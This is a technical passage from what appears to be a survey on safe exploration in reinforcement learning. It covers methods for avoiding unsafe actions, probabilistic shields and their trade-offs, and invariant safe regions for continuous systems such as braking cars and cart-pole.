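If a step causes damage or leads to a state where every action's entry is already minus infinity, the entry for the action taken becomes minus infinity permanently. The agent never takes that action in that state again, even when exploring at random. In effect, the update runs the backward procedure on the agent's own experience. It never rules out a safe action, because a safe action cannot cause damage or lead to a state with no safe actions.

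In cliff walking, this agent would fall at most eleven times, once for each entry that leads into the cliff, however long it trained.

Castellano and his co-authors tested the method on a maze where bumping into a wall was a violation. They trained 1,000 agents with the method and 1,000 ordinary Q-learning agents, all with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, and gave the ordinary agents a reward of minus infinity for hitting a wall. Both kinds learned to reach the goal about equally fast. Violations levelled off for the agents using the method, while the ordinary agents kept hitting walls because they chose their random moves without using the table.

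*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) calculates how long such learning takes. The paper begins with a row of machines, some of which cause damage with a fixed probability on each use. The agent discards a machine the first time it causes damage, so no machine causes damage more than once. Finding a machine that causes damage in 1% of uses takes 100 uses on average, and finding one that causes damage once in a million uses takes a million.

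In an MDP, the expected number of steps $N$ until the agent has found every unsafe action satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le (m+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\log(SA+1)$$

Here $\rho$ is a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, and $m$ is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the first possible damage. With 100 states, 4 actions, $m = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is about 72,000 steps. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 7.2 million steps. Finding the dangers usually takes much less data than finding a near-optimal policy, because the agent only has to see each danger and doesn't have to estimate values precisely.

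The bound assumes that the agent can try any action in any state at any time, which usually requires a simulator. An agent that doesn't know $\rho$ also cannot tell when it has finished, because an action that has never caused damage may be safe or may fail only rarely.

### Known rules and fallback policies

An agent using the backward procedure can avoid even the first violation if it knows the unsafe states and the possible next states. Including next states that can never occur makes the agent too cautious and may reduce its reward, but omitting one that can occur may cause a violation.

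A fallback policy, which the agent knows to be safe beforehand, is a weaker kind of knowledge. In building A, the corridor is a fallback policy, and it doesn't tell the robot anything about the door. It is more useful when the constraint is an expected-cost budget, because the agent can then spend the unused part of the budget on experiments. Suppose the budget is 1 per episode, the fallback policy costs 0.4 and no episode can cost more than 10. The agent can try something completely unknown with probability $q$ as long as

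$$0.4(1-q)+10q\le 1$$

This allows $q$ to be as high as 0.0625, or one episode in sixteen. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods with zero expected-cost violations generally depend on these two facts: a limit on the harm and a known margin below the budget. There is no such margin when the budget is zero.

Li and colleagues' main method starts with such a policy, but they also analyse a version that has to find one first. Its policies can exceed the budget during the search, but with high probability none do afterwards. The length of the search doesn't grow with the total number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

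The agent can also move away from a safe policy in small steps. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), each update reduces a safety margin by at most half of the agent's cautious estimate of that margin. If the agent is confident that a policy is at least 0.8 below a limit, the next update can move at most 0.4 closer to that limit. With high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the limits. This guarantee includes the first policy, so the agent must start with some margin.

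In *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2022), the agent treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. In unknown states, it takes the action it has tried least. When it risks exceeding its budget, it switches to an "escape policy" that returns to known states as quickly as possible. The agent plans this policy under worst-case assumptions about unknown states.

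With high probability, this method keeps the expected cost within the budget throughout learning. The guarantee assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. The budget must also be at least the highest cost of a single step, so that the agent can try at least one unfamiliar action without exceeding it. The method therefore cannot enforce a budget of zero.

### Inferring danger from neighbouring cells

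If danger changes gradually from place to place, an agent can learn about a cell without entering it. Suppose a row of eight cells has the safety values below. Cells with values under 0 are unsafe, and the agent knows that neighbouring values differ by at most 1.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent starts in cell 0 and measures 2, so cells 1 and 2 must have values of at least 1 and 0. It moves to cell 2, measures 3, and concludes that every cell up to 5 is safe. In cell 5 it measures 1, so cell 6 is also safe. In cell 6 it measures 0. Cell 7 could be as low as −1, so the agent stops at the edge of the safe region.

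Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeMDP, which also handles noisy measurements. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Once the agent has measured a few cells, the process gives every other cell an estimated value $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, which is small near measured cells and larger far from them. The agent expects the true value to lie in the interval

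$$\mu(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious it is. Let $l(s')$ be the lower end of the interval for a cell $s'$ that the agent already considers safe, and $h$ the lowest acceptable value. If safety values change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the agent can also treat a cell $s$ at distance $d(s,s')$ as safe when

$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$$

Before entering a safe cell, the agent must also be able to reach it from the cells it has already approved and to return to them through safe cells. The first condition excludes safe cells that lie beyond a danger, and the second excludes traps such as a crater the agent couldn't climb out of.

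Among the cells that meet all three conditions, the agent considers those where a favorable measurement could show that more cells are safe. It takes the shortest safe path to the one whose value is most uncertain, measures there and updates its estimates.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe cell and eventually explores everything that any method could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe cell and knows where each move leads. It also assumes that moves are deterministic, so it doesn't cover grids where the agent can slip.

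They tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover using height data from Mars. The area was 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares, and had a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin. They compared SafeMDP with four alternatives:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
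| No check that the rover can return | Soon got stuck |
| No safety limit | Attempted an unsafe slope at the edge of the crater |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
| All checks, but no preference for cells that could extend the safe area | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

The test used a much narrower interval than the theorem requires. The theorem's formula for $\beta$ contains the term $300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $\gamma_t$ is how much $t$ measurements can reveal. Even if $\gamma_t$ is 1, $t$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the interval extends more than 300 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. Under the model, a value has about an 8% chance of lying below that interval. The rover's clean record is therefore an experimental result that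 the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The agent's assumption about smoothness is itself prior knowledge. To get both safety and reasonable exploration, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the settings that describe how quickly the terrain varies. If the terrain had a sudden drop that the settings didn't allow for, the agent could judge a dangerous cell to be safe.

SafeMDP also explores the whole safe area even if the task needs only a small part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) fixes this with an add-on for ordinary learning algorithms. The ordinary algorithm suggests a decision, and the add-on carries it out only if it is provably safe. Otherwise, the add-on takes safe measurements relevant to that decision until it can approve the decision or rule it out.

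### Asking for help

A robot that can ask the building's caretaker about the door doesn't need to open it to find out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm.

In one model of learning from a mentor, the agent observes a situation at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

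Small risks add up over many steps, so a low average risk isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to shrink to zero as the number of steps grows. They also require the agent to ask for help in a shrinking share of steps.

To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that reusing an answer from a similar situation raises the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, if $L$ is 0.2 and the distance is 0.1, the risk rises by at most 2 percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know $L$.

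This assumption isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never does. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by also assuming that the agent knows a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's. The set must be simple enough that an ordinary learner could master it if mistakes were harmless.

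Suppose the mentor stops a vehicle whenever the fog is thicker than some fixed level, which the agent doesn't know. An adversary who chose the exact fog level each time could always pick one between the highest level at which the mentor has driven on and the lowest at which it has stopped, so the agent would never run out of doubtful cases. If the adversary can choose only a spread of levels, doubtful cases become rarer as the gap between those two levels narrows. Under conditions like these, the algorithm's total regret and its rate of asking both fall to zero.

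The guarantee makes the agent only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the guarantee brings the agent's chance close to 5%, not to zero.

### Doing nothing in unfamiliar situations

Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that has no mentor but already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either commits to this policy or abstains by doing nothing. It earns 0 and learns nothing if it abstains, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is positive in the most familiar situation and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from it.

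This rate of change limits how bad a mistake can be. At distance 10 with $L$ at 1, committing can lose at most 10 points. The agent therefore abstains beyond a set distance, $\ln T$ for a run of $T$ steps, which is about 14 for a million steps. It divides the area inside this distance into small boxes and commits in each box until its results show that committing there is harmful. Each mistake in this example loses at most about 14 points.

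Its average regret per step shrinks to zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but slowly when many numbers describe each situation. Total regret over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ with two numbers and $T^{11/12}$ with ten, plus the rewards the agent misses by abstaining in unfamiliar situations.

The two-building argument applies again when every situation is unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut place every situation at distance $T$ and compare two cases. In the first, committing always earns 1, and in the second it earns $1-LT$. If $L=1$ and $T=1{,}000$, an agent that never commits misses 1,000 points in the first case, while one that commits even once loses 999 in the second. No algorithm can keep the average loss per step close to zero in both cases.

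### Optimality in every environment

An agent that has to do well in every possible environment faces the two-building problem again and again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to be. The theorem has two premises:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones with random outcomes, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable, with probability 1.
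- The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly the highest possible reward for ever.

These premises imply that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible once the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability.

The agent can't permanently give up on any course of action, because in some environment consistent with everything it has seen, that course now leads to much higher rewards, and an agent that never checked would not be optimal there. It therefore has to try everything infinitely often, including courses of action that could destroy it. If each try carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, the chance of surviving endless tries is zero. The agent avoids this only if it can no longer reach a state in which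 it is destroyed, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. This would matter little for a chess program, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

An agent can meet this definition of optimality even after a disaster, because the definition compares its reward only with the best still achievable from its current position. For example, a rover stuck in a crater is optimal if it does as well as any rover could there.

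Cohen and colleagues respond by dropping the demand for optimality in every environment. Their agent, Mentee, explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot from exploring, and the probability that it defers falls to zero over time. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment where some mistakes were irreversible, it outperformed both a weak mentor and earlier agents designed to be asymptotically optimal.

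Mentee still needs prior knowledge. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and updates those probabilities as it learns. Plaut and colleagues point out that such methods require the true environment, or a close approximation, to be among the possibilities, and that the updates can take too much computation in a complex world.

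## Shields: blocking unsafe actions with a model of the environment

A shield uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. It applies this prior knowledge at every step of learning, so it checks random exploratory actions the same way it checks greedy ones.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They stated the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about sequences of events, such as "the taxi never enters a cliff cell". The shield needs only this rule, a simplified model of the environment, and the states and actions it monitors, so it doesn't depend on how the agent learns. In their tests, agents with shields performed at least as well as agents without them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*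 (2018, final version 2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues extended the idea to rules that tolerate some risk. They tested it on Pac-Man, where the agent has to avoid ghosts, and on a warehouse with several corridors.

### Building and applying a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that follows these steps:

1. The designer supplies a model that contains only the features relevant to safety. For a taxi, these are its position, the hazards and the slip probabilities, but not the fares.
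2. The designer states the safety rule and a threshold for acceptable risk.
3. Before training, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the risk of every action in every state.
4. During training, the shield looks up the agent's current state and allows only the actions whose risk is no higher than the threshold.

The risk of an action is the probability that a violation follows if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

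$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $s'$, and it equals 1 if $s'$ is unsafe. ViGIS-P is similar but counts only violations in the next state. To save computation, a shield can count only violations within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Jansen and his co-authors used a horizon of 10 steps.

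A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to ignore the others. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is too risky. The replacement might be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that the corrections can bias what the agent learns. Suppose an agent beside a cliff chooses to step off and the shield moves it away instead. If the agent records the harmless result under the action it chose, it will learn that stepping off is harmless. It may then fall if someone removes the shield after training.

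When no action in a state passes the check, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows the least risky actions, so an agent that starts in a dead end can commit a violation even with a threshold of 0.

### Zero tolerance

With a threshold of 0 and no limit on the horizon, a shield allows an action only if none of its possible next states is unsafe or a dead end. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls this the classical shield. If the agent does not start in a dead end, the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged.

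The reasoning is the same as for the backward procedure. The shield never allows an action that can lead to a dead end, and it blocks only actions that carry some chance of a violation.

A strict shield can block most of an agent's choices. Heck and colleagues tested the classical shield on a slippery grid of 15 cells with a pit. An agent that pursued reward and ignored safety had a 12.5% chance of falling in. The shield reduced this to zero but left only 2% of the agent's choices unchanged.

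### Thresholds for single actions

Jansen's shields are less strict because they compare each action with the safest one available. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta\cdot\text{risk}(s,a)\le V(s)$$

With $\delta$ at 0.5, the rule allows an action to be up to twice as risky as the safest one. But if the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every risky action for any positive $\delta$. Other threshold shields avoid this problem by comparing an action's risk with a fixed number, as Pranger and Könighofer's software does, or by limiting how far it may exceed the lowest available risk.

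None of these rules limits the total risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent makes three moves, and the last always has a 10% chance of a violation. On each of the first two moves, the agent can either take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a violation or continue without risk. Suppose the designer wants a total risk of at most 20% and sets a fixed threshold of 20% for each action. Taking one shortcut and then behaving as safely as possible has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, so the shield allows the first shortcut. If no violation occurs, the second shortcut also has a risk of 19%, so the shield allows it too. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%.

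The shield goes over the limit because it does not account for the risk the agent has already taken. Whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first, but a threshold shield treats both cases the same.

### Why no shield can do both

A shield with a memory could add up past risks, but it would still face a problem that Heck and colleagues prove is unavoidable. Suppose chance sends an agent to room 1 or room 2, each with probability 0.5. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the probability of a violation may be at most 0.5. There are four deterministic policies:

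| Exit in room 1 | Exit in room 2 | Probability of a violation | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose the agent arrives in room 1 and chooses the fatal exit. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. If it blocks the choice, it interferes with an agent that takes the fatal exit only in room 1, which is within the limit. If it allows the choice, it has to block the fatal exit in room 2, because otherwise an agent that always takes the fatal exit would exceed the limit. It then interferes with an agent that takes the fatal exit only in room 2, which is also within the limit.

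So no shield for this environment can keep every policy within the limit and also leave every acceptable policy unchanged. The theorem covers every limit strictly between 0 and 1, because adding a chance event at the start can scale the example's probabilities to match the limit. The conflict disappears at a limit of 0, where each room must be free of risk by itself and the agent's plans for the other room don't matter.

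### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

An optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit. It calculates the total risk as if the agent would behave as safely as possible everywhere except on the path it has actually taken. It keeps a running total along this path:

$$\text{incurred risk}=\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\left[\text{risk}(s_k,d_k)-V(s_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the path up to step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of that path, and $d_k$ is the agent's choice, which can be a random mix of actions. The shield allows a choice if the total is at most the limit minus $V(s_0)$, where $V(s_0)$ is the lowest achievable risk at the start.

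In the two rooms, this allowance is 0.5. A fatal exit in either room adds 0.5 × 1, which uses the whole allowance but doesn't exceed it. The optimistic shield therefore allows both fatal exits, even though an agent that uses both is certain to commit a violation.

A pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would take the greatest possible risks everywhere else. It keeps every policy within the limit but blocks many acceptable ones, including both policies with a single fatal exit. In the three-move example, an agent might toss a coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut. Its total risk is then 14.5% if it behaves as safely as possible afterwards and 23.05% if it also takes the second shortcut. With a limit of 20%, the optimistic shield therefore allows the coin toss and the pessimistic shield blocks it.

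A saturated shield keeps every policy it allows within the limit, and couldn't allow any other policy without losing this guarantee. The two rooms have many such shields, so the designer has to decide which policies to favour. One shield allows the fatal exit only in room 1, another allows it only in room 2, and a third allows it in each room with probability at most 0.5.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly for every environment. Instead, they approach one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's past choices and add each one to the allowed set only if the riskiest policy the new shield would allow is still within the limit. The order matters because a choice added early can use up risk that a more useful choice would have needed.

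The same method works without a log if the shield updates after each episode. Updating after every step would be faster, but it would break the guarantee. In the two-room example, if the agent reached room 1 and chose the fatal exit, the shield would immediately add that exit to its allowed actions, because it had not yet allowed the fatal exit in room 2. In a run that led to room 2, the shield would allow the fatal exit there in the same way. It would therefore never block a policy that always takes the fatal exit.

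The experiments compared these shields on four models, the largest with about 87,000 states. The results below are for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each entry gives the probability of a violation, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Shield | Power management, limit 0.05 | Smaller drone task, limit 0.2 | Larger drone task, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
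| None | 0.479 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Classical | 0, 77% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Threshold (additive) | 0.479, 100% | 0.240, 100% | 0.139, 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.161, 100% | 0.242, 100% | 0.586, 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0, 77% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Updated after each episode | 0.047, 84% | 0.160, 54% | 0.197, 73% |
| Built from a log | 0.050, 85% | 0.200, 66% | 0.200, 74% |

In two of these tasks, the threshold shield blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. In the larger drone task, the shield kept the agent within the limit and interfered less than the shields built from experience. A threshold shield can work well, but the designer has to check the total risk separately. The pessimistic shield was practically as strict as the classical one, although its limit was higher.

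The shields built from a log used a million steps of the agent's behaviour, but their permissiveness was usually close to its final level after 40,000. They need more memory than the simpler shields but answered more than 1,000 queries per second. The comparison measured how many choices each shield left unchanged but did not measure the agent's reward, and blocking a few choices could matter more than blocking many others.

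### Lava and a moving adversary

Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate shields on MiniGridSafe, their extension of a popular set of gridworlds. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles and moving adversaries, and generates the shield's model directly from the grid. They compared agents with and without a pre-shield on two grids, averaging five runs per setting.

In the first grid, the agent has to reach a goal without entering lava. On slippery tiles, it has a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on which way the tile tilts. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents kept some distance from the lava and earned high rewards early, with only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but entered the lava throughout training. Since the thresholds apply to single actions, they don't limit the total number of violations.

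In the second grid, an adversary patrols a fixed route and the agent has to reach the goal without being caught. In the shield's model, the adversary always makes the worst possible move for the agent, and the threshold is 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively, and the number of times the agent was caught rose steadily.

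In both the lava grid and taxi world, the agent can slip into a fixed hazard, but the violations have different causes. Westley and Rens's taxi had a threshold of 0, and its violations came from a check that looked only one step ahead and so let it enter two dead ends. The lava shield counts violations at any later time, but it allows some risky actions because its threshold is above 0. Lowering the threshold to 0 would prevent these violations if the agent starts outside the dead ends, but the agent could not finish the task if every route to the goal carried some risk.

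The adversary grid resembles the bank robber task, where both ViGIS variants avoided every violation while learning. The guard in that task moved at random, whereas this shield is designed for a worst-case adversary. At a threshold of 0, this makes no difference if both opponents can make the same moves, as the wandering and hunting guards can. At a threshold of 0.1, it would make a difference, because a random guard is less likely than a worst-case one to catch a robber who passes nearby. An adversary on a fixed patrol makes only some of the moves in the worst-case model, so the shield may be more cautious than necessary.

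### When the probabilities are uncertain

Like the backward procedure, a classical shield needs only the list of possible next states. A shield with a risk limit above zero also needs their probabilities, and errors in those probabilities can cause the true risk to exceed the limit.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield calculates the risk using the worst combination of probabilities in these intervals. Suppose an action has never led to lava in 1,000 tries. In a model with 500 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the interval for the probability of lava still extends to about 1%. After 20,000 tries without lava, it extends to about 0.05%.

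Because the interval never shrinks to zero, the method also needs either a list of the possible next states or a known lower bound on the nonzero probabilities.

This shield also needs more information from the agent, which must declare with each action how much risk it may take in each possible next state. The worst-case average of these amounts must stay within the agent's current budget. In the two-room example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, for an average of 0.5. The shield would then allow the fatal exit in room 1 but not in room 2. An agent that prefers the fatal exit in room 2 could declare the opposite. The declaration provides the information that Heck's shields lack, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

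If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit during and after learning. Under further assumptions, the shield also allows policies that earn nearly as much reward as the best safe policy, and the gap shrinks as more data narrows the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Their shields met the safety requirement, while shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact often failed it with small or moderate samples. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the requirement.

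The experiment used only 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds, so most of the support for the safety claim comes from the proof. The samples also came from a simulator, where dangerous actions did no damage. A robot that had to collect samples in the real world might commit violations before it had a shield.

### Updating the shield during learning

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) address this problem by having the agent learn the transition probabilities and the task together. The agent knows which next states are possible but not how likely each one is. By default, it updates its estimates and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

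A cautious shield can block safe actions, which prevents the agent from trying them and learning that they are safe. The agent therefore chooses 5% of its moves at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. These moves help it find better routes in some environments, but because of them the shield cannot prevent every violation during training. The estimated probabilities converge to the true ones if the agent tries every action often enough, but there is no guaranteed limit on the number of violations before then.

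The experiments covered five environments, with 100 runs of each configuration. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities. The final policies sometimes exceeded the 5% risk threshold, which applied to single actions. In an aircraft task, where the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes. The shield rarely found an action that met the threshold in this task, so it mostly fell back on the safest ones available. Updating the shield more often, every 250 episodes, raised the share of unsafe episodes to 12.9%.

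The horizon also had a large effect. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In the gravity task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in.

| Horizon in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
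| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At crossroads, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps protected the agent no better than one that looked ahead 25. The agent makes the decisive choice at the start, and these shields counted too little of the later danger to block the risky road.

### Shielding several steps at once

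A shield can also look further ahead by judging options, which are behaviours that continue for several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an option will finish safely. The method starts from the one-step safety probabilities of a probabilistic logic shield and learns from experience how these combine over several steps, so it doesn't need transition probabilities.

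Their shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated probability of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1, instead of blocking options. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose an option that is certainly safe and one that is safe half the time. The shield makes it choose the risky option one time in three, which lowers its overall risk from 25% to about 17%. A shield that blocked risky options could have reduced the risk to zero, because the certainly safe option was available.

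Ascari and colleagues prove that the equation for an option's safety has a single solution, and that repeated exact calculation reaches it if options have a maximum length. This supports their method of estimating danger, but it doesn't bound the number of violations or guarantee that a neural network will learn the right estimates.

They tested the method in simulated city driving, with ten random seeds. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, to imitate inertia. Option shielding led to 75% fewer violations than a one-step logic shield when the agent learned its safety estimates during training, and 98% fewer when it learned them beforehand. As with ViGIS-L, a simulator is the best place for this earlier learning, because the agent has to try dangerous options.

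### Whether the model only relocates the problem

A shield arguably only moves the safety problem into the model. Someone still has to identify the dangers, and if the model omits one, the shield will let the agent run into it. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, although they found the effort worthwhile in their experiments.

A shield proven to work in a model is guaranteed to protect a real robot only if the model covers everything that can happen. MiniGridSafe avoids this problem by generating the model and the grid from the same description, but nobody can generate an exact model of a street this way.

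Shifting the safety problem from the learner to the model can still make it easier. The model needs only the features relevant to safety. If no violations are allowed, it can include every outcome that might be possible, though this makes the shield somewhat more cautious. Engineers can also inspect the model before the agent moves, whereas an unshielded learner's mistakes show up when it acts. Once they have checked the model, they can use the same shield with different rewards and learning algorithms.

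Pranger and Könighofer's software also works only for small state spaces, because it has to list every state. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the designer must either divide their ranges into a finite number of cells or use a tool such as a barrier function, which describes the edge of a safe region with a formula.

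## Keeping a continuous system inside a safe region

Dividing a continuous system into cells works only when a few quantities describe its state. Splitting each quantity into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for a car's position and speed, and 100 million for the four measurements in cart-pole. Actions can be continuous too, such as how hard a driver presses the brake. For larger systems, a formula or a learned function has to replace the table of safe cells.

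Momentum adds another difficulty, because a violation can become unavoidable before the system reaches the boundary. Unlike a taxi in a gridworld, which can stop in any cell, a real car keeps moving after the driver brakes. The agent therefore needs an invariant safe region, a set of states that some available control can keep the system inside forever. This region plays the same role as the grid cells outside the dead ends.

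### Braking distance

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate of at most $a$. It stops after $v/a$ seconds, and its average speed while braking is $v/2$, so it needs a distance of

$$\frac{v}{a}\cdot\frac{v}{2}=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If a car's maximum braking deceleration $a$ is 2 m/s², it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s and 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s. If it is travelling towards a wall 3 metres away at 4 m/s, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it will hit the wall whatever it does.

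The invariant safe region contains the states in which the distance to the wall, $d$, is at least the braking distance, $v^2/2a$. Under full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts inside the region can stay inside it. As in taxi world, checking only one step ahead isn't enough. If the car chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, a one-step check would let it come within 0.4 metres of the wall at 4 m/s, a tenth of the distance it needs to stop.

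Yang and colleagues use a whole-number version of this problem as a test. The position runs from −20 to 20 and the speed from −15 to 15, and each action changes the speed by at most 2. A vehicle moving right at speed 6 covers another 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 units before it stops, so it is safe only at position 8 or below. The formula gives 9 units, and the other 3 arise because the speed drops only once per step. The vehicle can stop in time from 621 of the 1,271 permitted states, so slightly less than half are safe.

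### Cart-pole in the narrow zone

In Westley and Rens's cart-pole test, the cart had to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, but both agents kept leaving this zone. A calculation from the standard cart-pole equations suggests that a controller can stay inside it, which would mean the violations were avoidable. The calculation is not a published result. It applies to small pole angles and assumes that the test used the standard settings.

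In the standard version, each action pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons for 0.02 seconds. The cart has a mass of 1 kg, and the pole has a mass of 0.1 kg and a length of 1 unit. The result of each push is deterministic, and all four measurements start between −0.05 and 0.05.

Staying in the zone is easy if the agent doesn't have to keep the pole up. A full push changes the cart's speed by about 10 units per second every second, so a cart moving at 1 unit per second can stop within about 0.05 units. The constraint covers only the cart, so an agent about to leave the zone can brake and let the pole fall, which ends the episode but isn't a violation.

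Keeping the pole up as well is harder, because the cart has to move under the pole to catch it. Let $x$ be the cart's position and $\theta$ the pole's angle in radians, and consider the point two thirds of the way up the pole, at $p = x + \tfrac{2}{3}\theta$. For small angles,

$$\ddot{p} = 14.7\,(p-x)$$

The point accelerates away from the cart, which is how a falling pole behaves. Its velocity matters too, so it helps to define $q = p + \dot{p}/3.83$, where 3.83 is the square root of 14.7. Then

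$$\dot{q} = 3.83\,(q-x)$$

Because $q$ moves away from the cart, the cart can bring $q$ back only by going past it. Once $q$ is more than 0.5 units from the centre, the cart has to leave the zone or drop the pole.

At the start, $q$ is at most about 0.105 units from the centre. Even from the worst starting state, the cart needs to go only about 0.2 units from the centre to bring the pole back. Every push is at full force, but alternating left and right pushes can produce any average force between full left and full right, and a single push from rest moves the cart just a few thousandths of a unit.

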